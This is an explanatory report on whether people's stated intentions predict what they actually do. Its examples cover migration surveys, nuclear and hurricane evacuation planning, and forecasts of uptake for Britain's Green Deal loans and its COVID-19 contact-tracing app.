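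About 45% of the people who expected to move did so (5.9 out of 13.2), and about 8% of the others moved anyway. The 45% is a little uncertain, because Perales and Bernard also report that 14.9% of people changed address that year, and they don't explain why this is higher than 12.6%. If 14.9% is right, and the two groups whose expectations proved wrong are the size reported, then 53% of those who expected to move did so. Either way, roughly half of them stayed where they were.

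### Right total, wrong people

If a simulation of Australia in 2020 had assumed that everybody would do exactly what they had said, it would have forecast that 13.2% of people would move, close to the 12.6% who did. But it would have been wrong about one person in seven, and it would have predicted that more than half of the actual movers would stay. The total would have been nearly right only because about as many people unexpectedly stayed as unexpectedly moved.

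A literal simulation, which assumes that people do what they say, can match the 2020 total and still misjudge a policy's effect. At the 2020 conversion rates, the people who expect to move but stay are balanced by those who move without expecting to when about 12% of people expect to move. The actual share was close to that, at 13.2%. Suppose a government offers a moving grant and the share expecting to move rises by ten points, to 23.2%. The literal simulation now forecasts that 23.2% will move, while the uptake formula gives 16.3% if the 2020 rates still hold. In a town of 10,000 adults, that is 2,320 people against 1,630.

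Counting how many individuals the simulation gets right is also a poor test. Stated expectations were correct for 86.0% of people, while a baseline forecast that nobody moves would have been correct for 87.4%. But people who expected to move were almost six times as likely to do so as the others, so the expectations contain information that the baseline lacks. A useful test would compare how often the simulation's likely movers and likely stayers actually move.

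The pandemic hardly changed these rates. The 2019 figures imply that 44% of people who expected to move did so, as did 8% of everyone else. But policy can change how many people move without changing anyone's plans. Involuntary moves, such as evictions, fell from 2.1% of the population in 2019 to 1.6% in 2020. Perales and Bernard think the main cause was a six-month ban on evictions. A simulation driven only by people's intentions would miss this effect.

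Early in the pandemic, surveyed experts predicted that migration between Australian states would fall by 30%. It fell by 8.75%, so a forecast of no change would have been closer. Perales and Bernard suggest that generous income support reduced the pandemic's effect.

### Plans to leave the country

Emigrating usually takes more money and paperwork than moving across town, and researchers have trouble tracing people who have left. Janicka and Amirkhanyan (2026) still describe evidence linking migration intentions to later moves as scarce. The best studies follow named individuals, often through population registers.

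*Expectations' predictive power regarding international return and onward migration of immigrants* (Özer, Remund and colleagues, 2025) linked a 2015 survey of 4,158 immigrants in the Netherlands to the Dutch register, which showed who had left by 2020. *Can Migrants' Emigration Intentions Predict Their Actual Behaviors?* (Wanner, 2020) compared the stated intentions of migrants in Switzerland with their departures over the next two years. *Explaining emigration intentions and behaviour in the Netherlands 2005-2010* (Van Dalen and Henkens, 2013) followed native-born Dutch residents. *Selection of migrants and realization of migration intentions* (Gödri and Feleky, 2017) studied Hungarian speakers aged 20 to 45 in Transylvania, Romania.

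| Study | Who was asked | Followed for | Left, of those who planned or expected to | Left, of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanner | Migrants in Switzerland | 2 years | 71% | 4% |
| Van Dalen and Henkens | Native-born Dutch | 5 years | 34% | under 1% |
| Özer and colleagues | Immigrants in the Netherlands, on returning to their country of origin | 5 years | 27% | 4% |
| Gödri and Feleky | Hungarian speakers in Transylvania | 3 years | 17% | about 5% |

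In every study, people with plans to leave were several times as likely to go as people without them. But the share of people with plans who actually left varies so much that applying one country's rate to another is risky. Of 1,000 people who plan to leave, 170 would go at the Transylvanian rate and 710 at the Swiss rate. Özer and colleagues also cite a Swedish study in which only 10% of those who intended to leave did so within five years.

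Part of the variation comes from the survey question. Wanner's migrants were asked about the next two years, and Özer and colleagues suspect that this short horizon and the respondents' recent arrival help explain the high rate. But many people who plan to move still have not left several years later. *Emigration Intentions* (2008), an earlier working paper on the Dutch residents, found that 24% of those planning to emigrate had left within two years and 34% within five, so only about one in eight of those still at home after two years left in the next three.

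How well intentions predict moves also depends on what counts as a move. Of the immigrants who expected to return to their country of origin, 27% counted as having returned, but 39% either left the Netherlands at some point or disappeared from the register, which usually indicates emigration. In a Hungarian study that Gödri and Feleky describe, 10% of those who had planned to work abroad were abroad four years later, and another 7% had gone and come back. A planner forecasting rents might care only about those abroad at the four-year mark, while an employer might also care about those who came back.

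Here too, the totals don't show how poorly individuals' expectations matched what they did. About 4.7% of the immigrants in the Dutch survey expected to return within five years and 6.1% did, but only about one in five of the returners had expected to. Most of the other returners had expected to stay in the Netherlands.

People who carry out their plans also differ from those who don't. Among the Dutch who planned to emigrate, those who had not left were in poorer health than those who had. A simulation that moved everyone with a plan would therefore remove too many sick people from the towns they intended to leave, and understate the demand for care there. In the Hungarian study, nearly 20% of the men who planned to work abroad did so, compared with 12% of the women. Research on Mexicans planning to move to the United States also found that women were much less likely to go than men, apparently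 because they had underestimated the financial and social obstacles. Unexpected events such as illness or a natural disaster explained much less of the gap between plans and moves than sex did.

*Return migration of Dutch pensioners abroad*, a three-year follow-up, found that age-related changes and ties to the Netherlands made people more likely to return. It suggests that people who retire abroad may underestimate the long-term implications of the move.

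### Refugees who hope to go home

A single event can change many refugees' plans at once. In January 2025, a few weeks after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government, the UN refugee agency UNHCR surveyed Syrians in Egypt, Iraq, Jordan and Lebanon. About 27% intended to return within a year, compared with under 2% in the spring of 2024. A simulation based on the earlier survey would have predicted almost no returns.

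By late September 2025, UNHCR counted about one million Syrians who had returned from abroad since December 2024. Dividing the returns by the intentions would not measure how many people followed through, because the count includes many people from Türkiye, which the survey did not cover, and does not show whether those who returned had said they would. Still, the sudden rise in intentions did come before a large movement of people.

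In the late summer of 2022, 81% of the Ukrainian refugees whom UNHCR surveyed in Europe hoped to return one day, but only 13% planned to do so within three months. In early 2024 the share wanting to return one day was 65%, and UNHCR still recorded about six million Ukrainian refugees in Europe. Nobody can calculate a conversion rate for "one day", because a person who hasn't returned yet may still do so. Border counts don't show how many people have returned to stay, because many Ukrainians who cross into the country are visiting family and leave again. A town deciding how many schools to rebuild would learn more from the 13% than from the 81%, provided that someone checked after three months how many of those respondents had returned.

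Migrants who said they would return home but stayed may still have meant it. Özer and colleagues cite research on people who came to Europe from Senegal and the Democratic Republic of Congo intending to return. Many stayed because political and economic conditions at home got worse and because European visa policies were restrictive. Leaving is much riskier for a migrant who may not be let back in, so a rule meant to limit migration can also keep people from going home.

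### Do intentions at least show where people will go?

Policymakers have turned to surveys of migration intentions partly because much of the world lacks reliable figures on international migration. In *When Do Migration Aspirations Materialize?*, Auer, Helbling and colleagues point out that using surveys this way assumes a systematic link between intention and migration, which researchers had not firmly established at the international level.

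The main source on migration intentions is the Gallup World Poll, which covers more than 160 countries. According to a European Commission report on the poll, its interviewers ask separately whether people wish to move abroad, whether they plan to, and whether they are preparing to. In *Nearly 50 Million Worldwide Planning to Migrate Soon*, an older Gallup analysis, Esipova and Ray estimated that about 630 million adults wished to move, about 48 million planned to do so in the next twelve months, and 19 million were taking steps such as applying for a visa or buying tickets. About 33 times as many adults wished to move as were preparing to.

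Despite this, plans seem to track flows well at the country level. *Linking Migration Intentions with Flows* (Tjaden, Auer and Laczko, 2018) compared national averages of emigration intentions with official migration figures and found a strong association. *Less than 0.5 Per Cent of Adults Worldwide Actively Preparing to Migrate*, a summary of 2010–2015 Gallup data by IOM, the UN's migration agency, also describes the number of people planning to migrate as a good predictor of recorded flows. *Searching for a Better Life* (Böhme, Gröger and Stöhr, 2020) used online searches to measure intentions in countries of origin and found that they added strong predictive power to standard models of migration between pairs of countries.

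I find this evidence convincing for some purposes. If twice as many people plan to leave one country as plan to leave a neighbor of the same size, it is reasonable to expect more arrivals from the first, and a government could use that to decide which languages its caseworkers should speak. The evidence is much less useful for deciding how many beds to provide, because intentions and moves can be strongly correlated across countries whether most of the people who plan to move do so or very few do.

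Ranking countries by migration intentions can give the wrong order when the share of people who act on their plans differs between countries. If 10% of adults in one country plan to leave and 10% of those go, the outflow is 1% of adults. If only 6% plan to leave another country but 30% of those go, because they can travel without a visa, the outflow is 1.8%. Rankings based on intentions are most reliable among countries whose citizens face similar borders and costs. Last year's flows also predict this year's rather well, so a survey of intentions is worth its cost mainly when it shows a change that past flows don't.

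### How a simulated migrant decides

An agent-based model of migration needs a rule for when a person who plans to migrate does so. Klabunde and Willekens (2016), in *Decision-Making in Agent-Based Models of Migration*, reviewed the rules in use and judged them by eight criteria, the first of which was whether the theory behind the rule allows for a gap between intentions and behavior.

Standard economic models leave little room for a gap between what people intend and what they do. In a model of migration from East to West Germany after unification, people predict their chances of finding work and the costs of moving, and choose the place that makes them best off. The model reproduced the decline in migration over the years, but the Australian figures show that a model can match such a trend without correctly predicting who moves.

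Other modelers have built their rules on the theory of planned behavior. Klabunde and Willekens describe models of this kind by Kniveton and colleagues and by Smith. In a simple version of such a rule, one household weighs up one move:

I = (A + N) × P

A is the household's attitude. To calculate it, the modeler gives each outcome the household expects a value, multiplies that value by how likely the household thinks the outcome is, and adds up the results. N is the sum of what other people want the household to do, weighted by how much the household cares about each of them. P is the household's estimate of the chance that it could carry out the move, and I is the strength of its intention.

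Suppose an older couple lives in the flood district. They value a dry home at +5 and think moving has an 80% chance of giving them one, adding 4 to their attitude score, A. They value losing daily contact with their neighbors at −4 and think this is 60% likely, subtracting 2.4, so A is 1.6. Their daughter wants them to go (+1, with a weight of 2) and the neighbors want them to stay (−1, with a weight of 1), so the social pressure score, N, is 1. If they think their chance of managing the move, P, is 50%, their intention score, I, is (1.6 + 1) × 0.5 = 1.3. This is above the threshold of 1, so the model counts them as intending to go. If rising house prices elsewhere reduce P to 30%, I drops to 0.78 and they stay.

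Gödri and Feleky's Transylvanian data support part of this structure, since attitudes and the opinions of others affected migration only through people's intentions. But the rule still needs a second step, because not everyone who intends to leave does. The modeler can let households above the threshold move with a fixed probability, or only if a simulated bank grants them a loan. A past migration total alone is not enough to identify the right combination of threshold and probability.

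The rule must also produce people who move without having planned to. It can do so if the model recalculates every household's intention each month, so that a couple with no plan to move in January can decide to go after a flood in May. Other people plan to move but stay, and Özer and colleagues could not tell whether those people had been unable to leave or had changed their minds. The difference matters for policy because a loan helps a household that still wants to go but not one that has decided to stay.

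The values and weights in such a rule usually come from surveys or censuses. Duijndam, Botzen and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating sea‐level rise and human migration*, reviewed 15 statistical studies of how people respond to flooding, erosion and salty soil or water. Nine measured actual moves and six measured only intentions. Eight of the nine studies in developing countries measured moves, but five of the six in Australia, Canada and the United States measured intentions. Those five surveyed between 164 and 407 households each, and only once. A modeler simulating retreat from a rich country's coast would therefore find mostly stated intentions in this literature, with no record of whether those households later moved.

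Duijndam and colleagues found that flooding does not necessarily increase migration, and that severe floods even tend to reduce long-term migration in developing countries. Salinization and erosion generally did increase migration, though few studies covered them. A simulation that assumes each flood makes more households move could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

### What relocation planners ask for

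Governments are already deciding whether to relocate exposed communities or wait for people to leave on their own, and some of these decisions cannot be undone. *Bridging the Gap Between Climate Mobility Modeling and Policy Action* (Ober, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, examined whether models help governments make these decisions. It assessed 37 ways of modeling future climate-related movement. The researchers also asked 19 people what they needed from models. These people came from donors, national governments, urban and local planning, and activist and civil society groups.

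The participants consistently asked for help with winning political support, long-term strategy, designing projects and programs, and planning for particular communities, which current models are largely not built to provide. Almost all the models project movement to 2050 or later, but officials have to justify spending within budget cycles. Eleven of the 37 models cover only Bangladesh or the United States, so local planners elsewhere have fewer to choose from.

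Better models of individual decisions would not fix this quickly. Ober and colleagues note that the methods that capture those decisions most convincingly are the hardest to transfer to another place, and that migration data are patchy or missing where people are most vulnerable to climate change. The weights in the rule for the older couple, for example, depend on local house prices, family ties and the offer the couple receives, so a modeler who applies the rule to another river needs new data for almost every term.

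The most academic models reach few planners. The projections that participants knew best came from the World Bank, the news organization ProPublica and First Street, a US climate-risk company. Researchers have spent nearly three decades estimating how many people will move, and their estimates range from tens of millions to more than a billion. Ober and colleagues argue that policymakers may need better numbers less than they need guidance on which existing model to use for which question, and on which questions cannot yet be answered with any model. The Duke Center for International Development likewise concluded that forecasting models could not yet reliably predict the number of climate migrants, and recommended using them to explore a range of possible futures.

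A relocation office that buys homes in several rounds can gather some of the missing evidence itself. It can ask every owner beforehand how likely they are to sell, record who does, and use the first round's conversion rates to forecast the second. It would have to link the answers to addresses, as HILDA links its answers to people, because the office could not tell from total sales whether the owners who sold were the ones who had said they would.

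## Do people evacuate as they say they will?

People who flee a disaster are usually home again within days, so address registers seldom show that they left, and for a long time researchers could only ask them afterwards. Much of the argument over evacuation forecasts goes back to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which began on Wednesday, March 28, 1979. That Friday the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, closed schools, and told everybody within ten miles to stay indoors. By Saturday, 144,000 people living within 15 miles had left. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff cited an estimate that the governor's advice to leave applied to only about 2,500 people (NRC 1984).

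The geographers Donald Zeigler and James Johnson called this the "evacuation shadow phenomenon". They surveyed residents by mail, and Cynthia Flynn ran a telephone survey for the NRC. In both surveys, 91% of the evacuees mentioned danger or safety as a reason for leaving. At least 70% in the mail survey and 83% in the telephone survey also mentioned confusing or conflicting information. Since people could give both reasons, the surveys could not show which mattered more.

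The size of a shadow evacuation also depends on who counts as having received advice to leave. Pregnant women and small children normally travel with family, but even if each of the 2,500 took three other people along, they would total 10,000, or 7% of those who left. Officials were also discussing larger zones in public, and on the Saturday the NRC's chairman spoke of a possible evacuation out to 20 miles, so some people who lived well beyond the five-mile line may have thought they were following official advice.

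### The surveys at Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) was building a nuclear plant at Shoreham, in Suffolk County, New York. The NRC would not license it without an acceptable emergency plan for the zone within about ten miles. In February 1983 the county government refused to take part in the planning, and LILCO wrote its own plan, to be carried out mainly by its employees and contractors. The county argued before an NRC licensing board that the plan would fail, partly because far too many people would take to the roads.

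Its main evidence was a survey from May and June 1982, in which a firm directed by the sociologist Stephen Cole asked a large random sample of Long Islanders what they would do in three accident scenarios. In one, officials advised everyone within ten miles to evacuate.

| Where the families lived | Said they would leave | Number of families |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 miles | 78% | 7,800 |
| 6 to 10 miles | 70% | 16,000 |
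| Eastern Suffolk County | 46% | 27,000 |
| Western Suffolk County | 63% | 205,000 |
| Nassau County | 39% | 175,000 |

If people did as they said, about 431,000 families would leave, 17 from outside the zone for every one from inside it. The survey also implied that more than a quarter of the families inside the zone would stay when advised to leave.

LILCO commissioned its own polls, which gave lower figures. In one, 43% of respondents at first said they would evacuate, and 29% still said so after the interviewer gave them more information. In another, the share in Nassau County fell from 32% to 19%. LILCO used the differences to argue that answers depended on the question's wording and on what respondents knew. A witness from the firm that conducted the first of these polls agreed that such a survey could not accurately predict what people would do in an emergency.

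The NRC's staff sided with the utility. They relied on Dennis Mileti, a sociologist who had studied many disasters. He testified that people respond to the risk they perceive at the time, and that this perception depends mainly on whether official messages are clear, consistent and specific. The staff called Three Mile Island an information disaster and contrasted it with the January 1982 radiation release at the Ginna plant near Rochester, New York, where officials gave timely facts and no mass evacuation followed. But the Ginna accident was much smaller, so it is weak evidence about how people would respond to a severe one.

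Cole replied for the county that the survey was meant to give only a rough estimate of how many people would leave. He and other county witnesses argued that Long Islanders feared radiation because they could not see or feel it, and that many did not trust LILCO, so even a perfect message might not keep them at home. Two of the witnesses reanalyzed data from Three Mile Island and concluded that fear that predated the accident indirectly affected who left. One of them conceded that the model left about 69% of the variation in behavior unexplained.

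The drop from 43% to 29% shows that information affects the answers, but the lower figure applies only if a frightened public would receive the information and believe it. Even LILCO's lowest figure for Nassau, 19%, would mean about 85,000 families leaving, based on the number of families that the county's survey implied for Nassau. That is more than three times as many as would leave from inside the zone.

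The board ruled on April 17, 1985 that the poll results "have no literal predictive validity", because respondents lacked the information they would have in a real emergency (LILCO, 1987). It accepted that some shadow evacuation was likely and treated the polls as confirming that people feared radiation, but it found that the public would mostly act on the information it received during an emergency. The NRC's staff argued from the simulated clearance times that even a substantial overresponse would not make the evacuation of the zone ineffective. They also pointed out that NRC rules set no maximum evacuation time, so the county had to show more than that traffic would be heavy.

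The plan also relied on people doing their jobs. In a county survey of school bus drivers in September 1982, 69% said they would first get their families to safety, and only 24% said they would go straight to work. In response, the staff cited more than 6,000 interviews by Ohio State University's Disaster Research Center, which had found no emergency worker who abandoned a post. But those interviews covered people who already had emergency duties, such as police officers and nurses, and bus drivers may not see themselves as emergency workers. An NRC appeal board later ordered another hearing on whether the drivers would be available.

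In 1987 the county presented another survey. Half of Long Island households said they would go to a LILCO reception center to have their radiation level checked if the company advised it. The county estimated that this would be more than 1.3 million people. LILCO had planned for 30% of the population of the ten-mile zone. It asked the board to strike most of the testimony, arguing that the earlier ruling had settled whether polls could predict behavior.

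No accident tested either forecast. LILCO agreed to sell the plant to New York State for one dollar, six weeks before the NRC issued the operating license. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*, the plant never operated largely because of concerns about emergency planning. The county had lost the argument about surveys, but because it refused to take part in the planning, the utility had no local government to run an evacuation.

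### What an evacuation-time study assumes today

Nuclear plant operators now follow the NRC's *Criteria for Development of Evacuation Time Estimate Studies*, revised in 2021. The operator first estimates how many vehicles will leave. It takes the number of residents from the census, usually assumes one to three people per vehicle, and adds vehicles for tourists, commuters, schools, hospitals and people without cars. It then estimates how long each group needs to get ready and feeds the departures into a traffic simulation of the area's lanes, junctions and signals. The operator runs the simulation for different seasons, times of day and weather, and for cases such as a festival or a closed highway lane.

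The results are the times it takes 90% and 100% of the zone's population to leave. Officials normally rely on the 90% time. The model assumes that everyone leaves, so it doesn't predict how many people would comply.

Under the guidance, operators assume that 20% of permanent residents outside the evacuated area will also leave. The assumption covers residents out to at least 1.5 times the evacuated distance, or 15 miles for a ten-mile zone. Sites can skip this step if they have fewer than 50,000 evacuees and the shadow traffic from these residents would be less than half of the main flow.

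The guidance describes the 20% as a fixed value for standardized assessments and cites the NRC's *Enhancing Guidance for Evacuation Time Estimate Studies* (2020) in support. That study modeled traffic at a small, a medium and a large site and varied the assumptions, including the size of the shadow evacuation. The main case for 20% is therefore that changing the share has little effect on clearance times near the plant, rather than a count of how many people leave. At Three Mile Island, roughly four in ten people within 15 miles left.

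An NRC summary of the agency's research gives a figure close to 20%, but it covers people's lifetimes, while modelers need the share who leave in a single emergency. In a telephone survey, about 23% of respondents said they had been in an emergency that required part of their community to evacuate, and had left without being told to. Someone who had lived through three emergencies and left in one could give that answer.

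The claim that the share hardly matters has some support. At Indian Point, the plant with the most people living nearby, the operator's analysis found that a 60% shadow evacuation added about 40 minutes to a clearance time of 11 hours. The NRC gives two reasons for this. First, shadow evacuees delay others only if they crowd the roads leading out of the zone, and there are usually more roads farther from a plant. Second, fewer people leave as the distance grows. The first reason depends on geography, and the Indian Point result may not hold on Long Island, where most routes off the island run west through the most crowded part of the area.

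These studies still use stated intentions. The guidance lets operators assume that half of the residents without a car will get a lift, partly because more than half of respondents in a national survey said they would offer one. It also cites the 1979 evacuation of Mississauga, Canada, where observed behavior supported the same figure. Unlike the 20% figure, the lift assumption has therefore been checked against what people did.

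### Who leaves

Hurricanes allow better tests because they return to the same coasts and give several days' warning. In *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (2016), Huang, Lindell and Prater combined 38 studies of responses to real hurricane warnings with 11 that asked people how they would respond to a hypothetical storm. The strongest influences on evacuation included an official warning, living in a mobile home or a risk area, seeing neighbors leave, and expecting severe harm. Of the 11 factors they could compare, 10 had effects of similar size in the real and hypothetical studies.

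A modeler can therefore use stated intentions to estimate which households are more likely to leave and how much an order raises the odds, but the comparison does not show that the overall share is right. Suppose an order doubles the odds of leaving in both kinds of study. If 30% of households would really have left without the order, 46% leave with it. If 60% of survey respondents say they would leave without the order, 75% say they would leave with it. The survey gets the order's effect on the odds right, but its forecast is still 29 points too high. Reviewers found the same weakness in choice experiments about purchases, which got the trade-offs right but often misjudged how many people would take part.

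Even the factors that influence people's stated plans may not always influence what they do. Kinateder, Kuligowski and colleagues (2015), in *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, list a survey in which tourists who felt more at risk were more willing to say they would flee a hurricane. They also list a study that interviewed residents about a hurricane they had lived through and found no link between perceived risk and evacuation. The two studies covered different people, so they do not prove that perceived risk affects stated plans and actual evacuation differently, but they are a reason to check whether it does.

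Mobile phone data can now supply the missing overall share. Researchers infer where a phone's owner lives from where the phone is at night, and count the owner as evacuated if the phone then stays away from home while a warning or order is in force. Long, Chen and Rohla's *Political storms* (2020) used the locations of 2.7 million smartphones in Florida and Texas. During Hurricane Irma in 2017, 45% of Floridians who had probably voted for Hillary Clinton evacuated, compared with 34% of probable Trump voters. Earlier hurricanes had shown no such gap, and the researchers attributed the gap to conservative media dismissing the hurricane warnings. Anyone surveying residents the year before would have had no reason to ask about this.

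*Estimating wildfire evacuation decision and departure timing using large-scale GPS data* (Zhao et al., 2022) studied the 2019 Kincade Fire in California. About 46% of the people it could classify inside the warning and order zones complied. More than half of all evacuees either left before any warning or order reached their area or lived outside the zones. A model in which everybody under an order leaves and 20% of the others do would have been wrong about both the people under orders and the others.

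Phone records miss people without smartphones, and the evacuation rate calculated from them depends on how long a phone must be away before the researcher counts it as an evacuation. They also don't record what owners intended, so they can be used to estimate how many people left, but not how many of those who planned to leave did. Measuring that would require surveying phone owners before a storm and, with their consent, tracking their phones through it.

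Intentions also go out of date. Hurricane Milton struck Florida's Gulf coast in October 2024, thirteen days after Hurricane Helene had flooded much of the same shoreline. Residents surveyed that summer had given their answers before that flooding. Phone data from both storms can show how the same neighborhoods responded each time, which an old survey cannot.

### When they leave

*Hurricane Evacuation Expectations and Actual Behavior in Hurricane Lili* (Kang, Lindell and Prater, 2007) compares what Gulf coast residents had expected to do in a hurricane with what the same people did when Lili arrived in 2002. They accurately predicted where they would get information, how they would travel, how many vehicles they would take and what kind of shelter they would use, but were less accurate about how long they would need to prepare.

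Research on building fires supports the same conclusion. Kinateder and colleagues report that people can spend as long deciding and preparing to leave as they spend getting out, or longer, and that most evacuation models oversimplify this stage. In one study they list, occupants of the World Trade Center who thought the situation was serious on September 11, 2001, delayed less than the others. But people answering a questionnaire before an emergency don't know how serious the situation will look, or whether a child will be at school when they are told to leave.

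Departure times also depend on when the order comes, which residents cannot predict. The Eaton Fire near Los Angeles broke out on the evening of January 7, 2025, and officials did not order western Altadena to evacuate until about nine hours later. Nearly all of the fire's deaths occurred there. Residents who had intended to leave when told may have been asleep. Modelers estimating departure times should therefore use records from earlier evacuations, such as phone data or traffic counts, and simulate a late order as a separate case. For nuclear plants, the NRC research included runs with faster and slower preparation.

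### By what route

People's stated intentions are good evidence of some of what they will do in an evacuation. The Lili study suggests that planners can believe people about whether they will drive, how many cars they will take, and whether they will go to relatives, a hotel or a public shelter. From these answers, planners can work out the number of vehicles and roughly where they will go.

Route choice is a separate question, because drivers change their route when they meet a jam or a roadblock. In its guidance, the NRC asks operators to match the expected evacuation routes and suggests a method in which simulated drivers choose roads according to the traffic. In the Carnegie Mellon stadium simulation, programmed rules also determined movement. Officials can change the roads too, as Florida did when it opened highway shoulders to traffic before Hurricane Milton.

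Sometimes people cannot evacuate as they planned because traffic blocks the road. In January 2025, drivers fleeing the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles abandoned their cars in stalled traffic, and a bulldozer pushed the cars aside so that fire engines could get through. A survey of intended routes would not have predicted this. Traffic counts and a model of the road network are better evidence for predicting such blockages than anything residents can say in advance.

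### What the errors do to clearance time

Suppose the river in the flood district is rising and officials order its 2,000 households to leave. Of these, 80% go, in one car each, which makes 1,600 cars. The only road out carries 1,000 cars an hour, and a neighboring town of 5,000 households, which received no order, uses it too. If the cars set off at an even rate between hour a and hour b, the time T at which the last one gets out is

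T = the larger of b and a + N/K

where N is the number of cars and K is the number the road can carry in an hour. The first term applies when the road has room to spare, and the second when a queue forms.

| Share of the neighboring town that leaves | Cars on the road | Departures | Last car out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,600 | Hours 0 to 2 | 2.6 hours |
| 40% | 3,600 | Hours 0 to 2 | 3.6 hours |
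| 20% | 2,600 | Hours 0 to 4 | 4.0 hours |
| 40% | 3,600 | Hours 0 to 4 | 4.0 hours |
| 20% | 2,600 | Hours 1.5 to 2 | 4.1 hours |
| 20%, by another road | 1,600 | Hours 0 to 2 | 2.0 hours |

Doubling the shadow evacuation adds an hour when people leave quickly, but nothing when they take four hours to set off, because then the road is never full. This is one way the NRC's models can show little effect from shadow evacuees even if the assumed share is wrong. Traffic from the neighboring town also doesn't delay the district if the town has its own way out.

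Timing matters most when there is a deadline. If water covers the road three hours after the order, everybody in the first row gets out. In the fifth row, the same households use the same road but start an hour and a half late, so 1,100 cars are still waiting when it floods.

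## What happened when policies were planned on expected uptake?

A government that offers people a loan or an app can compare the number of users with its forecast within months, whereas many evacuation plans are never tested by an emergency. Three British policies allow such a comparison: the Green Deal, which lent people money to insulate their homes; the COVID-19 contact-tracing app; and automatic enrolment, which puts workers into a pension unless they object. Far fewer people took the loans than the government expected. A smaller share of people used the app than had told researchers they would, while more workers stayed in their pensions than officials had assumed.

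### Loans for insulating homes

From 2013 the Green Deal let households in Great Britain borrow the cost of insulation or a new boiler and repay it through their energy bills. Under its "golden rule", the repayments could not exceed the expected saving on the bill, so a household would pay no more than before if the estimate held.

The UK government's *Final stage impact assessment for the Green Deal* describes the microsimulation used to forecast demand. The model divided Britain's homes into 3,866 types by features such as size, heating fuel and existing insulation. Each year, a share of the households in each type considered a Green Deal. For those households, the model calculated the cost of each improvement, the bill saving and the repayments. It dropped any option that broke the golden rule and gave the rest a probability of acceptance.

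The probabilities came from an early 2011 survey of 2,023 homeowners and private tenants. After a detailed explanation of the scheme, respondents picked one of four packages and said whether they would take it. The packages differed in the type of improvement, the saving, the repayment period and the price of the initial assessment. Each person made this choice about six times, and consultants fitted a statistical model to the choices. According to the Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Understanding potential consumer response to the Green Deal* (2011), the research aimed to capture people's initial response to the idea.

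A worked example in the impact assessment assumes that, of the owner-occupiers of 100,000 houses with unfilled cavity walls, 26% consider insulation in a given year. Of those, 20% insulate the walls, 49% add loft insulation and 31% do nothing, so about 18,000 take a Green Deal in a single year. According to the National Audit Office's *Green Deal and Energy Company Obligation* (2016), 14,000 households in the whole of Great Britain had actually taken one by the end of 2015, almost three years after the launch.

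Several of the model's assumptions pushed the forecast up. One was that everybody had heard of the scheme. The 26% came from the same survey, taken when energy suppliers had a legal duty to cut emissions and were promoting subsidized wall insulation. The government attributed the high figure to that promotion, which it expected to shift to other kinds of insulation once the new scheme began.

After hearing the Green Deal explained, 75% of respondents preferred its loans to paying up front. In another government survey, only 13% of people who had recently bought an energy-saving or home-improvement product had used finance. The government took the difference as a sign of what the Green Deal could achieve, but hypothetical bias would have produced the same difference.

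The government compared its estimates with pilot schemes and found them broadly consistent. But local schemes of this type had attracted people with interest-free finance, and with improvements such as double glazing that generally failed the golden rule. Green Deal loans carried interest of 7% to 10%. Agreement with the pilots therefore supported the estimates only for a better offer than the one the government later made.

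The government's central forecast was about £1.12 billion of lending, made up of £303 million in 2013, £392 million in 2014 and £423 million in 2015. Actual lending over the period was £50 million. The government also published a low forecast of about £1.01 billion and a high one of about £1.33 billion, but all three assumed the same number of installations and differed only in how many people would borrow to pay for them. The range therefore left out the main uncertainty, the number of installations, and its lower end was 20 times the actual lending.

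The error was expensive because the department spent most of the money before people took out loans. By March 2015 it had spent £240 million on advice services, accreditation, grants and support for a finance company. That was close to the £225 million it had planned, and worked out at about £17,000 for each loan. Fourteen private companies and one local authority had put £44 million into the finance company, and the department did not expect to recover its own £25 million loan to it. In the central scenario, the loans would have saved 27.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over the lifetime of the improvements made in the first ten years. The department later estimated the saving at 0.4 million tonnes and thought most of that would probably have happened anyway. It stopped funding the loans in July 2015.

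The paperwork explains some of the shortfall. A household needed an assessment, a quote, a credit agreement and any necessary permissions, and only half of the people who applied for a loan got one. But even if every applicant had succeeded, lending would have been roughly £100 million, less than a tenth of the forecast, because most of the expected borrowers never applied.

Consultants who reviewed the model had advised the department not to forecast uptake from the survey. The department went ahead, partly because it thought a market-based scheme carried little financial risk for the government. It never tested the final design on consumers. A trial in a few towns, with real loans at real interest rates, could have measured how stated interest converted into uptake, for a small part of the £240 million.

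### A phone app against COVID-19

In spring 2020, several governments hoped that an app could warn people who had been near somebody infectious quickly enough to replace lockdowns. *Effective Configurations of a Digital Contact Tracing App* (Hinch, Probert and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea for NHSX, the technology unit of England's health service. It used an agent-based model of a city of one million people, later released as OpenABM-Covid19. Each simulated person meets the same household members and colleagues regularly and meets others at random, for instance on public transport. When an app user reports symptoms, the app asks that person's contacts from the previous seven days to stay at home.

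The result depended on assumptions about behavior. Hinch and colleagues assumed that 80% of people with symptoms would isolate with their households, whether or not they had the app. They also assumed that everyone who received a warning would isolate at first and that 2% would give up each day, leaving about 75% still isolating after 14 days. They ran the model at uptake levels from no smartphone users to all of them, in steps of five percentage points, rather than choosing a single forecast. The app could suppress the epidemic if 80% of smartphone users, or 56% of the population, had it and people over 70 continued to shield.

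Researchers used surveys to estimate whether that many people would install the app. In *Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19*, Altmann, Milsom and colleagues (2020) asked 5,995 people in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the United States between March 20 and April 10, 2020. About 75% said they would probably or definitely install it, including at least 68% in every country. They cautioned that intentions might not turn into installations, since people's sense of urgency would fade and many would never hear of the app.

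Their sample was also skewed toward people willing to install the app. Four in ten of those who agreed to take part did not get past a comprehension check on how the app worked, and in a second German survey, people who answered such questions wrongly were less willing to install it. A simulation that applied the 75% to the whole population would have assumed that everyone was as willing as the people who passed the check.

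The British government released its contact tracing app in England and Wales on September 24, 2020. Estimates of its uptake differ widely because researchers counted different things. *Public Adoption of and Trust in the NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* reports 21 million downloads, or 56% of smartphone owners aged 16 and over, but only 28% of people had recently been using it. In a British panel, 41% were using the app in November 2020, and 12% of those users later stopped (*Adoption and continued use of mobile contact tracing technology*). Of the panel's non-users, 36% said they had no suitable phone. Couper, Jäckle and Horn therefore split uptake into stages: owning a smartphone, owning one that can run the app, installing the app and using it.

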